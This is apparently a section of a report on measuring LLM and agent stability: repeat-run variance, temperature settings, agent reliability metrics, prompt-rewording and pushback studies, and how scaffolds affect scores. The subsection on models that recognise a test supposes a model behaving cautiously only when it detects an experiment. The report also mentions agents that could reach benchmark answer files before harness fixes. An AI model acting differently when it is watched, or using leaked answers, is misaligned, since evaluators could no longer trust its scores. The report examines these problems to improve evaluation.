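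It is also unclear why the local model varied at all. Nicholson ran it on one GPU with a batch size of 1, and according to He, a constant batch size should give constant answers. One possible cause is that the software stored its work on a prompt and reused it in the next run. As He found, processing a prompt in different pieces can also change the order of addition.

Nicholson reports fixed seeds for the local model, yet nearly all of its answers at temperature 0.7 were different. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. If every run had started from the same seed, most answers should have matched. The script may have set the seed once and then continued drawing through all 30 runs. Reports that use a fixed seed therefore also need to state when the generator restarts.

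The study supports He's finding that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers on a hosted service. Its figures are weak evidence about current frontier models, because it tested only two small models and measured wording rather than meaning.

### Agents that repeat a task five times

Small differences between runs are more likely to matter in an agent, because it writes many more tokens than a chatbot and acts on them. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing between runs, a 1,000-token answer would change about 10 per cent of the time and a 20,000-token task about 86 per cent of the time. An agent may still reach the same result through different steps, so a test has to distinguish changes in the result from changes in the steps.

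Rabanser and colleagues make this distinction in a study first published in February 2026 and later accepted by the machine learning conference ICML. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the use of time and money across repeated runs |
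| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success, scored in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score because an average could hide a rare but severe failure. Of the four dimensions, only consistency measures stability across repeated runs.

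The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and a task counts as solved only if the agent leaves the booking database in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times.

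The preprint contained a mistake in the metric for outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent succeeds or fails at the same tasks each time. For each task, the original formula divided the variance of the five outcomes by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of successful runs, and subtracted the result from 1. But the researchers calculated the variance with the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, this made the ratio 1.25 for every task with mixed outcomes. The resulting score was −0.25, which the software replaced with 0.

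Four readers noticed the mistake independently. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the corrected formula as (2p̂ − 1)²:

| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The preprint in effect reported the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. If all five runs agreed on 60 of an agent's 100 tasks, one run differed on 25 and two differed on 15, the agent would score 0.60 under the old formula and about 0.70 under the new one.

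The researchers describe the fix as a change in how they calculate the variance, but the divisor also had to change. With the new variance and the old divisor, every mixed task would still score 0. The corrected formula divides by one quarter, the largest variance a pass-or-fail outcome can have. As a result, it no longer adjusts for the agent's success rate, although the original formula was meant to. The lack of this adjustment is why agent C scored so well earlier.

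The corrected score also depends on the number of runs, K. For a task that an agent solves with probability p, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. A task with a 50 per cent chance of success would score 0.20 on average over five runs and 0.10 over ten, even though the agent behaves the same way. Results from a five-run study and a ten-run study are therefore not directly comparable.

In the tracker's final results, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported a range of 0.30 to 0.75 for the preprint. The correction can raise a score of 0.30 to at most 0.55 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.36), but the two ranges also cover different sets of models, and the test software changed between the two sets of results.

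The software changes stopped the agent from opening a folder that contained GAIA's correct answers, seeing the benchmark's name in file paths, and visiting websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers also repaired tools that had prevented the agent from doing some tasks. For example, a missing software component had made it fail every task with an Excel file. Faults like this inflate outcome consistency, because a task that always fails gets a perfect score. Outcome consistency also counts five different wrong answers as five identical failures, so it doesn't measure whether the answers themselves were stable.

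Agents were more consistent in the mix of actions they chose (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order in which they took them (0.58 to 0.78). The scores for time and money correspond to a typical spread of about 21 to 39 per cent of the average. An operator might therefore see the same task succeed twice but cost noticeably more the second time.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones from the same family, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Nicholson cites an earlier study with a similar pattern. At temperature 0, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters always repeated their answers, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs.

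### Whether reliability still lags behind accuracy

The preprint's main conclusion was that agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. According to Princeton University, this still holds after the corrections. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are clearly more accurate than earlier versions. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither of these two models is more reliable than its predecessor.

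The tracker's scores support this conclusion most clearly for consistency. Two agents have almost the same combined consistency score, 0.76 and 0.77, although the first has an accuracy of 27.6 per cent and the second 80.0 per cent.

The evidence is weaker for the overall reliability score, because some of its parts have less room to improve than others. Robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so that third of the score can hardly rise. Predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 and tends to rise with accuracy. The least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7 per cent and an overall reliability of 0.69, compared with 74.6 per cent and 0.87 for the agent with the highest reliability score. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of that difference in reliability. The consistency scores are therefore a better guide than the overall score for a buyer who wants to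 know whether an agent will behave the same way each time.

The researchers also note that reliability can lag behind accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The researchers doubt the trend will continue that way, because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be as hard as the step from 90 to 99 per cent.

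### Why temperature 0 cannot be a common rule

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, so that sampling wouldn't add variation. The models classed as reasoning models, six of the 15 in the final version, offered no temperature setting, so they ran on their vendors' defaults. If those defaults allow random sampling, these models' scores include sampling variation that the other scores don't. The study found reasoning models generally more reliable, but it can't show how large the difference would be under equal sampling.

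This problem has become more common with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7, which do not let testers set the temperature. A rule requiring temperature 0 would exclude these models or, worse, lead testers to report a setting that never reached the model, as the Lyon team did.

Even where a model accepts temperature 0, the setting hides much of what a stability test is meant to detect. For example, two moderation models might have to label a comment "allowed" or "blocked". The first gives "allowed" a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.51. At temperature 0, both answer "allowed" every time, apart from occasional rounding effects. At temperature 1, two runs agree 98 per cent of the time for the first model but only 50 per cent for the second. The second model's probabilities are nearly even, so a small change to the comment could reverse its answer.

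Temperature 0 also makes agents look more reliable than many users will find them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, in which case the study overestimates how reliable they would be.

A fixed seed doesn't solve these problems. At temperature 0 it has no effect, because there is no random draw. At higher temperatures it repeats the draws, but small changes in the probabilities can still alter the answer. If it does make every run identical, it removes the variation that a repeat-run test is meant to measure. A seed is useful for finding a fault or checking a calculation, but a test of ordinary behaviour needs new draws for each run.

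Reasoning effort is even harder to standardise than temperature. Temperature has the same mathematical definition everywhere, but each vendor defines "high" effort for itself, so two models set to "high" may write very different amounts of reasoning before they answer. Rabanser and colleagues avoid part of this problem by listing GPT-5.2 without reasoning and with medium reasoning as separate entries. This shows how the setting affects one model, but not which level of another vendor's model is equivalent.

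### Identical settings or vendor defaults

A common protocol could require identical settings for every model or leave each on its vendor's defaults. In an invented example, model X has a default temperature of 1 and model Y a default of 0.3. At those defaults, two runs of the same request agree 70 per cent of the time for X and 85 per cent for Y. With both set to 0.7, the rate is 78 per cent for each. Y will therefore give more repeatable answers to a customer who never changes the settings, but because the difference comes from the default temperature, a customer who can change it has no reason to prefer Y for its stability.

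Testing with identical settings shows how models compare when they sample in the same way. This suits research into the effects of training or model size, particularly with open models that a laboratory can run itself. The comparison can include only models that accept the chosen values, and testers need to confirm that the settings took effect. One check is to send a prompt with many possible answers repeatedly at a low and a high temperature. If the answers vary equally at both, the service may be ignoring the setting.

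Testing with vendor defaults measures how much variation a customer will see without changing any settings. It works for every model, including those with no temperature setting, so more models can be compared. However, the score then depends on the vendor's configuration as well as the model. A vendor could improve the score just by lowering the default temperature, and an unannounced change of default could look like a change in the model. The test record should therefore give the date and any published default values.

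Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where possible and used defaults elsewhere. This keeps more models in the study but tests the two groups under different settings, so a difference between the groups may come from the settings. Comparisons within each group remain valid. A tester with enough budget can run every model on its defaults, then repeat the test at a shared temperature for the models that allow it. The gap between a model's two scores shows how much of its variation comes from the default setting.

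## Experiments that change wording, order or conversation

Researchers write many versions of a question that differ only in ways that ought not to matter, then compare the model's answers. They may rephrase the request, list the options in another order or dispute the model's first answer. Repeating an identical request can't show whether the model would act the same way after these changes.

### One gamble in many wordings

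In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities had models choose between a sure amount of play-money tokens and a gamble that pays 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each of the eleven amounts 50 times, so each version of the prompt yields 550 choices. The researchers use these choices to estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model is indifferent between the two options. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion.

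The researchers then vary the prompt. They use 37 structural variants, which reword it without changing the information, for example by writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance". They also use 31 semantic variants, which add a sentence that might sway a model but shouldn't, such as a note that a financial adviser will review the answer. Finally, they swap the order of the two options, present the eleven amounts together or separately, and ask for the answer as multiple choice, as free text or in JSON, a format for structured data.

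For repeats of one prompt, the score is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent. For each kind of change, it is the largest difference between the certainty equivalents, and for the two sets of rewordings the researchers first leave out the most scattered fifth. All the scores are in tokens:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
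| None (repeats) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Structural rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic addition | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

These numbers are spreads, so a higher number means a less stable model. Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in the researchers' table, but they call the spreads "stability" scores and describe it as "substantially more stable than the other models". The label also makes their account of older OpenAI models confusing, because they report that "stability" falls from one generation to the next and conclude that newer models are more stable. That conclusion fits the numbers, since a smaller spread means a more stable model.

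A buyer who read only the sentence about Opus 5 would pick the model whose answers changed most. A standard can prevent this by fixing the direction of the scale. It could call the quantity a spread, with 0 as best, or convert it to an agreement score, with 1 as best.

Some of the spread across wordings may also be ordinary variation between runs. The paper defines the score for repeats as the standard deviation of the measured certainty equivalent, which could refer to single passes through the eleven amounts or to estimates averaged over 50 passes. If 0.312 is the figure for single passes, averaging reduces it to about 0.04, and the effects of wording on Opus 5 are real. If it is the figure for averaged estimates, 37 reruns of one unchanged prompt would score roughly 0.7 to 0.8 by the trimmed measure, close to the 0.860 that Opus 5 gets for structural rewordings. The 1.459 for presenting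 the amounts together or separately would stand out in either case.

### What a spread of zero means

The results for three of the four models hardly changed, partly because the game uses only whole tokens. A model that prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens but prefers 10 sure tokens to the gamble gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, wherever between 9 and 10 its real switching point lies. A rewording could move that point from 9.1 to 9.9 without changing any of the model's choices.

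A bigger doubt is that the item may not test an attitude to risk at all. A model can multiply 20 by 0.5, compare the result with the sure amount and take the larger number. The calculation gives the same result in every wording, so a model that does this will look stable whether or not it has a stable attitude to risk. Researchers at Rethink Priorities suspect that this is why newer models look more stable. Among full-size OpenAI models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is as close to risk-neutral as the whole-token steps allow. Earlier models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

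The researchers checked this explanation with realistic scenarios in which models tended to be risk-averse. In some, the bad outcome was just a lower quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Rewording three of these moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalised scale. In others, the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Rewording three matched cases moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06, although the models were just as far from maximising expected value. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the scenario lets it settle on one rule, such as "take the higher average" or "never let the bridge close", and that when the prompt doesn't establish which rule applies, the model makes a new judgement each time, which small changes can alter.

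Stability on the 20-token gamble also does not carry over to larger sums. In a separate experiment with dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about $9.2 million for certain, giving up about 8 per cent of the average value. Over the same range, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving up about 5 per cent to about 15 per cent. Telling the models who would receive the tokens had uneven effects. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it played for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases.

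People, too, often become more careful with larger stakes or with someone else's money, and the researchers treat these shifts as a matter of consistency across different tasks, not as failures of stability. Still, the shifts make a near-zero spread on one arithmetic item weak evidence of a settled attitude to risk. For Opus 5, greater responsiveness to context might explain some of the movement when the prompt includes an added sentence about a financial adviser. It is a poor justification for the 0.95 tokens that depend on which option comes first, since the order carries no information.

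### Personality questionnaires

Questions that need no arithmetic avoid this problem. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave models two personality questionnaires designed for people, with 71 statements in all, such as "Is talkative" and "Starts quarrels with others". The models rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The test, called PERSIST, put the statements in 250 random orders and reworded each statement in 100 ways.

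In their abstract, published in March 2026, Tosato and colleagues report testing 25 open models and collecting more than two million responses. The methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models used only in the reasoning experiment. Most of the comparisons use 23 models, only four of which have 50 billion parameters or more.

The main result is that even models with over 400 billion parameters have a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale when only the order of the statements changes. A model that rates a statement 4 in 225 of the 250 orders and 3 in the other 25 has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3, so the figure can mean that one answer in ten moves by one point. Variation of that size matters for a test that ranks models by small differences in personality. It is weaker support for Tosato and colleagues' warning that answers two or three standard deviations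 from the mean could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour, because three standard deviations of 0.3 is less than one point.

PERSIST presents the statements one at a time and keeps earlier statements and the model's ratings in the conversation, so a new order gives most statements a different history. Tosato and colleagues note that shuffling has no effect without that history. Reordering therefore tests conversational stability as much as rewording stability.

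The effects of paraphrasing and of conversation history depended on the size of the model:

| Comparison | 19 models under 50 billion parameters | 4 models of 50 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing against reordering | No clear difference (p = 0.244) | Paraphrasing causes more variation (p < 0.01) |
| With conversation history against without | History causes more variation (p < 0.001) | History causes less variation (p < 0.001) |

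The small p-values for the large models need careful interpretation. Tosato and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for conversation history, which can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 when the units are four models. They must have used smaller units, probably individual statements. If so, the result shows that the effect was consistent across statements in these four models, but not that it holds for large models in general. Across all 23 models, however, history also tended to steady answers more as model size increased (ρ = −0.51, p = 0.013).

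Compared with their answers as an ordinary assistant, models' answers varied less when they were told to respond as a Buddhist monk and more when they were given a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia. Rewriting the questionnaires to suit language models, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", did not clearly change the variation (p = 0.286). The instability is therefore unlikely to come only from asking models about human feelings.

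Larger models gave steadier answers overall, but also more extreme ones, with higher scores for traits such as agreeableness and lower scores for traits such as narcissism. A model that already rates "Is helpful and unselfish with others" at 5 cannot rate it any higher. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling may explain part of the apparent gain in stability.

Reasoning made answers less stable. In GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, variation rose with each level of reasoning effort, and models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic varied more with reasoning than without. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes different justifications in different runs, which lead to different ratings. Rethink Priorities found that reasoning moved early OpenAI models towards one answer, but the results differ because its items were gambles, which can be worked out as a sum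 with one result, whereas reasoning about an item such as "Can be tense" can support many ratings. The temperature also matters. Tosato and colleagues used 0 for most experiments but 0.6 for this one, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. At 0.6, a rating given after a page of reasoning depends on hundreds of random draws instead of one.

### Histories and pushback

PERSIST's conversations contain only more questionnaire. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, add turns that resemble ordinary use. They take questions from existing benchmarks and surround them with "baits":

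| Bait | What the user adds | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A wrong answer, as the user's own belief | After the question |
| Mimicry | A false statement, such as "Note: the area is 0" | Before the question |
| Are you sure? | Only those words | After the question |
| Context | A true remark on the same topic | Before the question |

A separate simulator writes earlier turns for an invented user, who has one of 18 first languages, a high or low level of education and an assertive or tentative style, and who sometimes mentions health insurance. The benchmarks are AIME and GSM8k (mathematics), HealthBench (medical questions) and StrongReject (harmful requests that a model should refuse). The first three measure capability. StabilityBench turns all four into tests of conversational stability by counting how often a result changes.

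The degradation rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. The flip rate is the share of all questions on which correctness changes in either direction. If a model first gets 60 of 100 questions right, then gets 9 of those wrong and 6 others right, its accuracy falls only from 60 to 57 per cent, but both rates are 15 per cent. Neither rate counts a change from one wrong answer to another.

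Kondrup and colleagues report degradation rates above 15 per cent for all four baits in every model family they tested. Their highest reported rate on HealthBench is 27.2 per cent, for the context bait, which they define as relevant to the topic but call "irrelevant context" in the results. Simulated histories degraded up to 12.5 per cent of answers on StrongReject and more than 17 per cent on HealthBench.

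It is unclear how much of this the baits caused, because the study describes no control in which the same question runs twice without a bait. Agent B from the earlier example, which solves every task with probability 0.7, would have a degradation rate of 30 per cent and a flip rate of 42 per cent even without a bait. Kondrup and colleagues average over five seeds, which makes these rates more precise but does not remove the changes that come from rerunning the question. A control would supply a baseline to subtract. If plain repeats changed 12 per cent of correct answers to wrong ones and "Are you sure?" changed 17 per cent, the bait would account for about 5 percentage points.

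The samples are also small. AIME supplied 15 problems, so for a model that solves 12 of them, losing one answer gives a degradation rate of 8 per cent. On StrongReject, the altered prompts may also not have kept their original meaning. Kondrup and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check this, and at least 93 per cent of the altered prompts passed on each of the other benchmarks, but only 35 per cent passed on StrongReject. They attribute part of the shortfall to GPT-4o-mini refusing to handle harmful requests. That may be right, but most of the altered StrongReject prompts remain unconfirmed.

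Kondrup and colleagues state that they used a temperature of 0.7 for all models, including GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, but OpenAI's service may not have accepted that setting. In the forum post *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who requested 0.1 from GPT-5 nano quotes the resulting error, which states that the model supports only the default value of 1. A user in another thread, *GPT-5 models*, quotes the same error for 0.2 and recommends deleting the setting, with GPT-5 mini in the example code. Kondrup and colleagues do not explain how they got round this restriction. Their software may have dropped the setting before sending the request, in which case the GPT-5 models ran at 1 while the Gemini and Mistral models ran at 0.7. A higher temperature would normally add flips, so the mismatch would probably make GPT-5 look less stable. Either way, readers can't assume that the vendors'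 models were compared under equal settings.

The result can also depend on whether a study scores what a model reports about itself or what it does. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played an assigned persona through a long conversation. Between turn 6 and turn 18, their average self-ratings changed by 0.20 points or less. Observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points over the same turns, depending on how the prompt described the persona. A study using only a self-report questionnaire would have found the persona stable, even though the models were expressing it less in conversation.

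### Predicting which answers will move

Bait studies find unstable answers by testing for them, while Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, try to predict them from inside the model. They borrow from philosophy the idea that a belief is stable if it stays probable when one also assumes other things one does not reject. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

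Their measure applies to a statement P that the model believes:

γ(P) = share of non-rejected statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given another statement x, and t is the lowest probability among the statements that count as beliefs. For example, there may be 200 other statements that the model doesn't reject. If Pr(P | x) stays above t for 176 of them, γ is 0.88. The researchers estimate these probabilities with a probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to sort statements into true, false and neither. The probe estimates Pr(P | x) from the sentence "Given x, P".

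They applied this to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical γ was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. To see whether γ predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs of similar probability but different γ, asked the model whether each was true, and disputed its answer three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, the model's support for its first answer changed more for beliefs with lower γ.

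The direction is consistent, but the effect is small and uncertain. The median difference was between 0.011 and 0.026 in probability per challenge, depending on the topic, and only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero. The measure of movement treats a rise in support the same as a fall, so it does not show whether the model gave in.

For comparisons across vendors, γ has two drawbacks. It requires a model's internal activations, which customers of a hosted service never see. Its value also depends on how Pr(P | x) is estimated. When Dies and colleagues used another method, they got similar rankings but scores much closer to 1. Two laboratories using different methods could therefore report γ values of 0.88 and 0.95 for the same model.

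### Accuracy can rise while stability falls

A prompt that elicits more correct answers can make a model look less stable. For example, a model might give the same wrong answer to a question in all five runs, then answer correctly in three runs out of five with a new prompt and repeat the wrong answer in the other two. Accuracy on that question rises from 0 to 60 per cent, but the share of matching pairs of runs falls from 100 to 40 per cent (4 of 10).

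Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang (2026) report a similar pattern in *Trait and Consistency Evaluation*. Using their TraCE-LLM protocol, they gave five models multiple-choice questions from three capability benchmarks in three styles: a plain prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning and an adversarial prompt meant to put the model under stress. They ran each combination five times, collecting 10,125 answers. Smaller models became more accurate but less stable under the adversarial prompts, which the researchers call the adversarial compensation effect.

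Stability here mainly means how much the explanations vary. A panel of models scores each explanation from 0 to 10 for depth of reasoning and for originality, and the analysis includes the coefficient of variation of those scores. This coefficient can rise even when the scores are no more spread out. If the average depth falls from 8 to 4 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the coefficient doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. An adversarial prompt that only made explanations shorter and shallower would therefore appear to reduce stability, so the average and standard deviation should appear next to the coefficient. The gain in accuracy also needs a wide margin of error, because the 10,125 answers in this design cover only 45 questions per benchmark.

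Brom and colleagues also found that 17.8 per cent of correct answers lacked an adequate justification. A test that records only the chosen option would count these answers as fully stable as long as the option stayed the same, even if the reasons changed in every run.

### Sensitive models or strict graders

Concern about wording grew out of work on capability benchmarks. According to Tosato and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between prompts with the same meaning. Changes as small as an added space, different punctuation or reordered options could have large effects.

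Critics replied in 2025 that much of this sensitivity came from rigid answer matching. Suppose a model chooses the same options in two prompt formats and gets 80 of 100 questions right. In the first format it always gives the option's letter, but in the second it writes out the option's text for half of its correct answers. A grader that accepts only letters would score the model at 80 per cent in the first format and 40 per cent in the second.

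Each view accounts for some of the current results. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was the same across the least scattered four fifths of the rewordings, and it didn't change when the options were reordered or the amounts appeared together instead of separately. It moved by 0.185 tokens when the answer format changed. We would expect this pattern if wording had largely stopped mattering but the answer format still mattered. StabilityBench may contain the same artefact, because it grades mathematics by exact numerical match. A model that replies to "Are you sure?" with "Yes, I am" has kept its answer without repeating the number, and the grader will record a failure unless it allows for this.

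Strict matching can't explain the variation in PERSIST, where models had to reply with a single digit and invalid replies spoiled at most 0.35 per cent of runs in any experiment. It also doesn't fit the results for Claude Opus 5, where changing the answer format mattered least of the five changes to the prompt. In both cases, the better explanation is that the models' choices themselves changed.

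### Models that recognise a test

A model can also look stable because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model picks the cautious option whenever a prompt looks like an experiment, and otherwise weighs each case on its merits. It makes the same choice for every rewording of an obvious experiment, so the spread is zero, but a customer cannot use that score to predict how the model will handle real requests.

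The tests above are easy to recognise as tests. PERSIST's prompt opens with a statement that the model is taking part in a psychological evaluation, and paraphrasing or reordering doesn't remove that sentence. Rethink Priorities' prompt introduces a choice game. Tosato and colleagues concede that a model might adjust its answers if it recognises a test, but argue that random orders and a focus on variation may make pretence harder. That is plausible for a model maintaining an elaborate false profile, but less convincing for one that gives the most agreeable answer to every statement, because that rule is easy to follow in any order.

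Models may respond differently when they recognise a test, and comparing artificial items with lifelike ones gives a first indication of how much. In Rethink Priorities' study, rewording barely changed the answers of three of the four frontier models on the token gamble, but it shifted certainty equivalents by 0.15 to 0.24 in the three lifelike scenarios without a stated consequence. The researchers attribute this gap to the lack of a clear rule to apply, but test recognition would also produce it. Separating the two causes would require pairs of items with the same content, one presented as a test and the other as ordinary work, and a record of how often the model identifies each as a test.

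### Why scores from different sets of rewordings don't compare

The studies differ in which changes they count as irrelevant, who writes them and how they express the result:

| Study | Changes | Source of the changes | Result expressed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* | 37 rewordings, 31 added sentences, order, presentation, answer format | A fixed list published with the study | Largest difference, in tokens |
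| Tosato and colleagues | 250 orders, 100 paraphrases per statement | Random shuffling; a Qwen model, checked by two of the researchers | Standard deviation on a 1–5 scale |
| Kondrup and colleagues | Four baits, simulated users | Templates and generated text, checked by GPT-4o-mini | Share of results that change |
| Dies and colleagues | Three challenges in six possible orders | A fixed set | Average change in probability |
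| Brom and colleagues | Three prompt styles | Templates | Variation in scores for explanations |

Converting all the results to one unit would not make them comparable, because the largest difference between versions tends to grow with the number of versions. If wording shifts a score at random, with a standard deviation of 1, two versions will differ by 1.1 on average, but the highest and lowest of 37 will differ by about 4.3. Leaving out the most scattered fifth, as Rethink Priorities does, reduces this growth but does not remove it. The study's scores for 37 structural rewordings are therefore not directly comparable even with its own scores for two option orders.

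Measured stability can also depend on who writes the paraphrases. Qwen3-235B wrote those used in PERSIST, and 13 of the 23 models in the main comparisons belong to the Qwen family. Its phrasing may be more familiar to Qwen models than to Llama or Gemma models, which would make the Qwen models look steadier. Researchers could test this by using paraphrases written by several vendors' models or by people.

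The mix of changes in a test set can determine which model ranks as more stable. In an invented example, model X changes its answer in 20 per cent of trials when the options swap places and in 2 per cent when the wording changes, while model Y does so in 5 and 10 per cent. If half the variants are swaps and half are rewordings, X averages 11 per cent and Y 7.5 per cent, so Y looks more stable. With one swap for every nine rewordings, X averages 3.8 per cent and Y 9.5 per cent, so X looks more stable. Both sets could be labelled "100 meaning-preserving variants", and readers would need separate figures for swaps and rewordings to see why the rankings differ.

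## Experiments on agent software and graders

Testing a chatbot means sending it a question and scoring the reply. The result of an agent test also depends on the scaffold, the machine where the agent works and the rule that decides whether a run succeeded. Most experiments on these parts measure capability, usually as the share of tasks solved, so they show how much software can change a score but not how stable an agent's behaviour is.

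### What a scaffold decides

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to change a flight booking. The scaffold writes the model's instructions, lists the tools the model may call and carries out each call. If the booking tool returns an error, the scaffold may try again, show the error to the model or end the task. When the conversation gets longer than the model can read at once, the scaffold drops or summarises the earliest part. It also limits the number of steps and how long the task can run.

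These choices can change repeat-run stability even if the model behaves identically. Suppose the booking tool fails at random 10 per cent of the time and the model does everything else correctly. If the scaffold stops at the first error, 90 per cent of runs succeed, and two runs agree 82 per cent of the time. If it retries twice, a run fails only after three errors in a row, so two runs agree 99.8 per cent of the time.

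A score measures a model and its agent tool together. The research organisation Epoch AI reports each result on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal, for a combination of model and agent tool. Some of these tools set the reasoning effort themselves, and testers can neither correct the level nor find out what it was.

Many researchers call the scaffold a "harness", which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness that sends out tasks and collects results. The names below are the ones their developers use.

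### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a capability benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, published two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score comes from a Standard harness, which gives every vendor's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

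| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, which was "max" for the first and "high" for the second. When both use "max", the gap is 35.9 points. The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. Going from "low" to "max" adds 45 points on the Standard harness and less than one on the Provider Adapter. Studies of reasoning effort that used only one of these harnesses would therefore reach conflicting conclusions depending on which one they used.

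OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9 per cent, and news reports compared it with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness, which TNW's own launch coverage had not mentioned when it made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, so its gain over Sol is still large but 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

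### How much comes from the scaffold and how much from the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among leading models. Part of the evidence comes from public leaderboards. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models differed by 4.9 points under one standardised scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code.

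Public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real faults in open-source software. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one condensed the context, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

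| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

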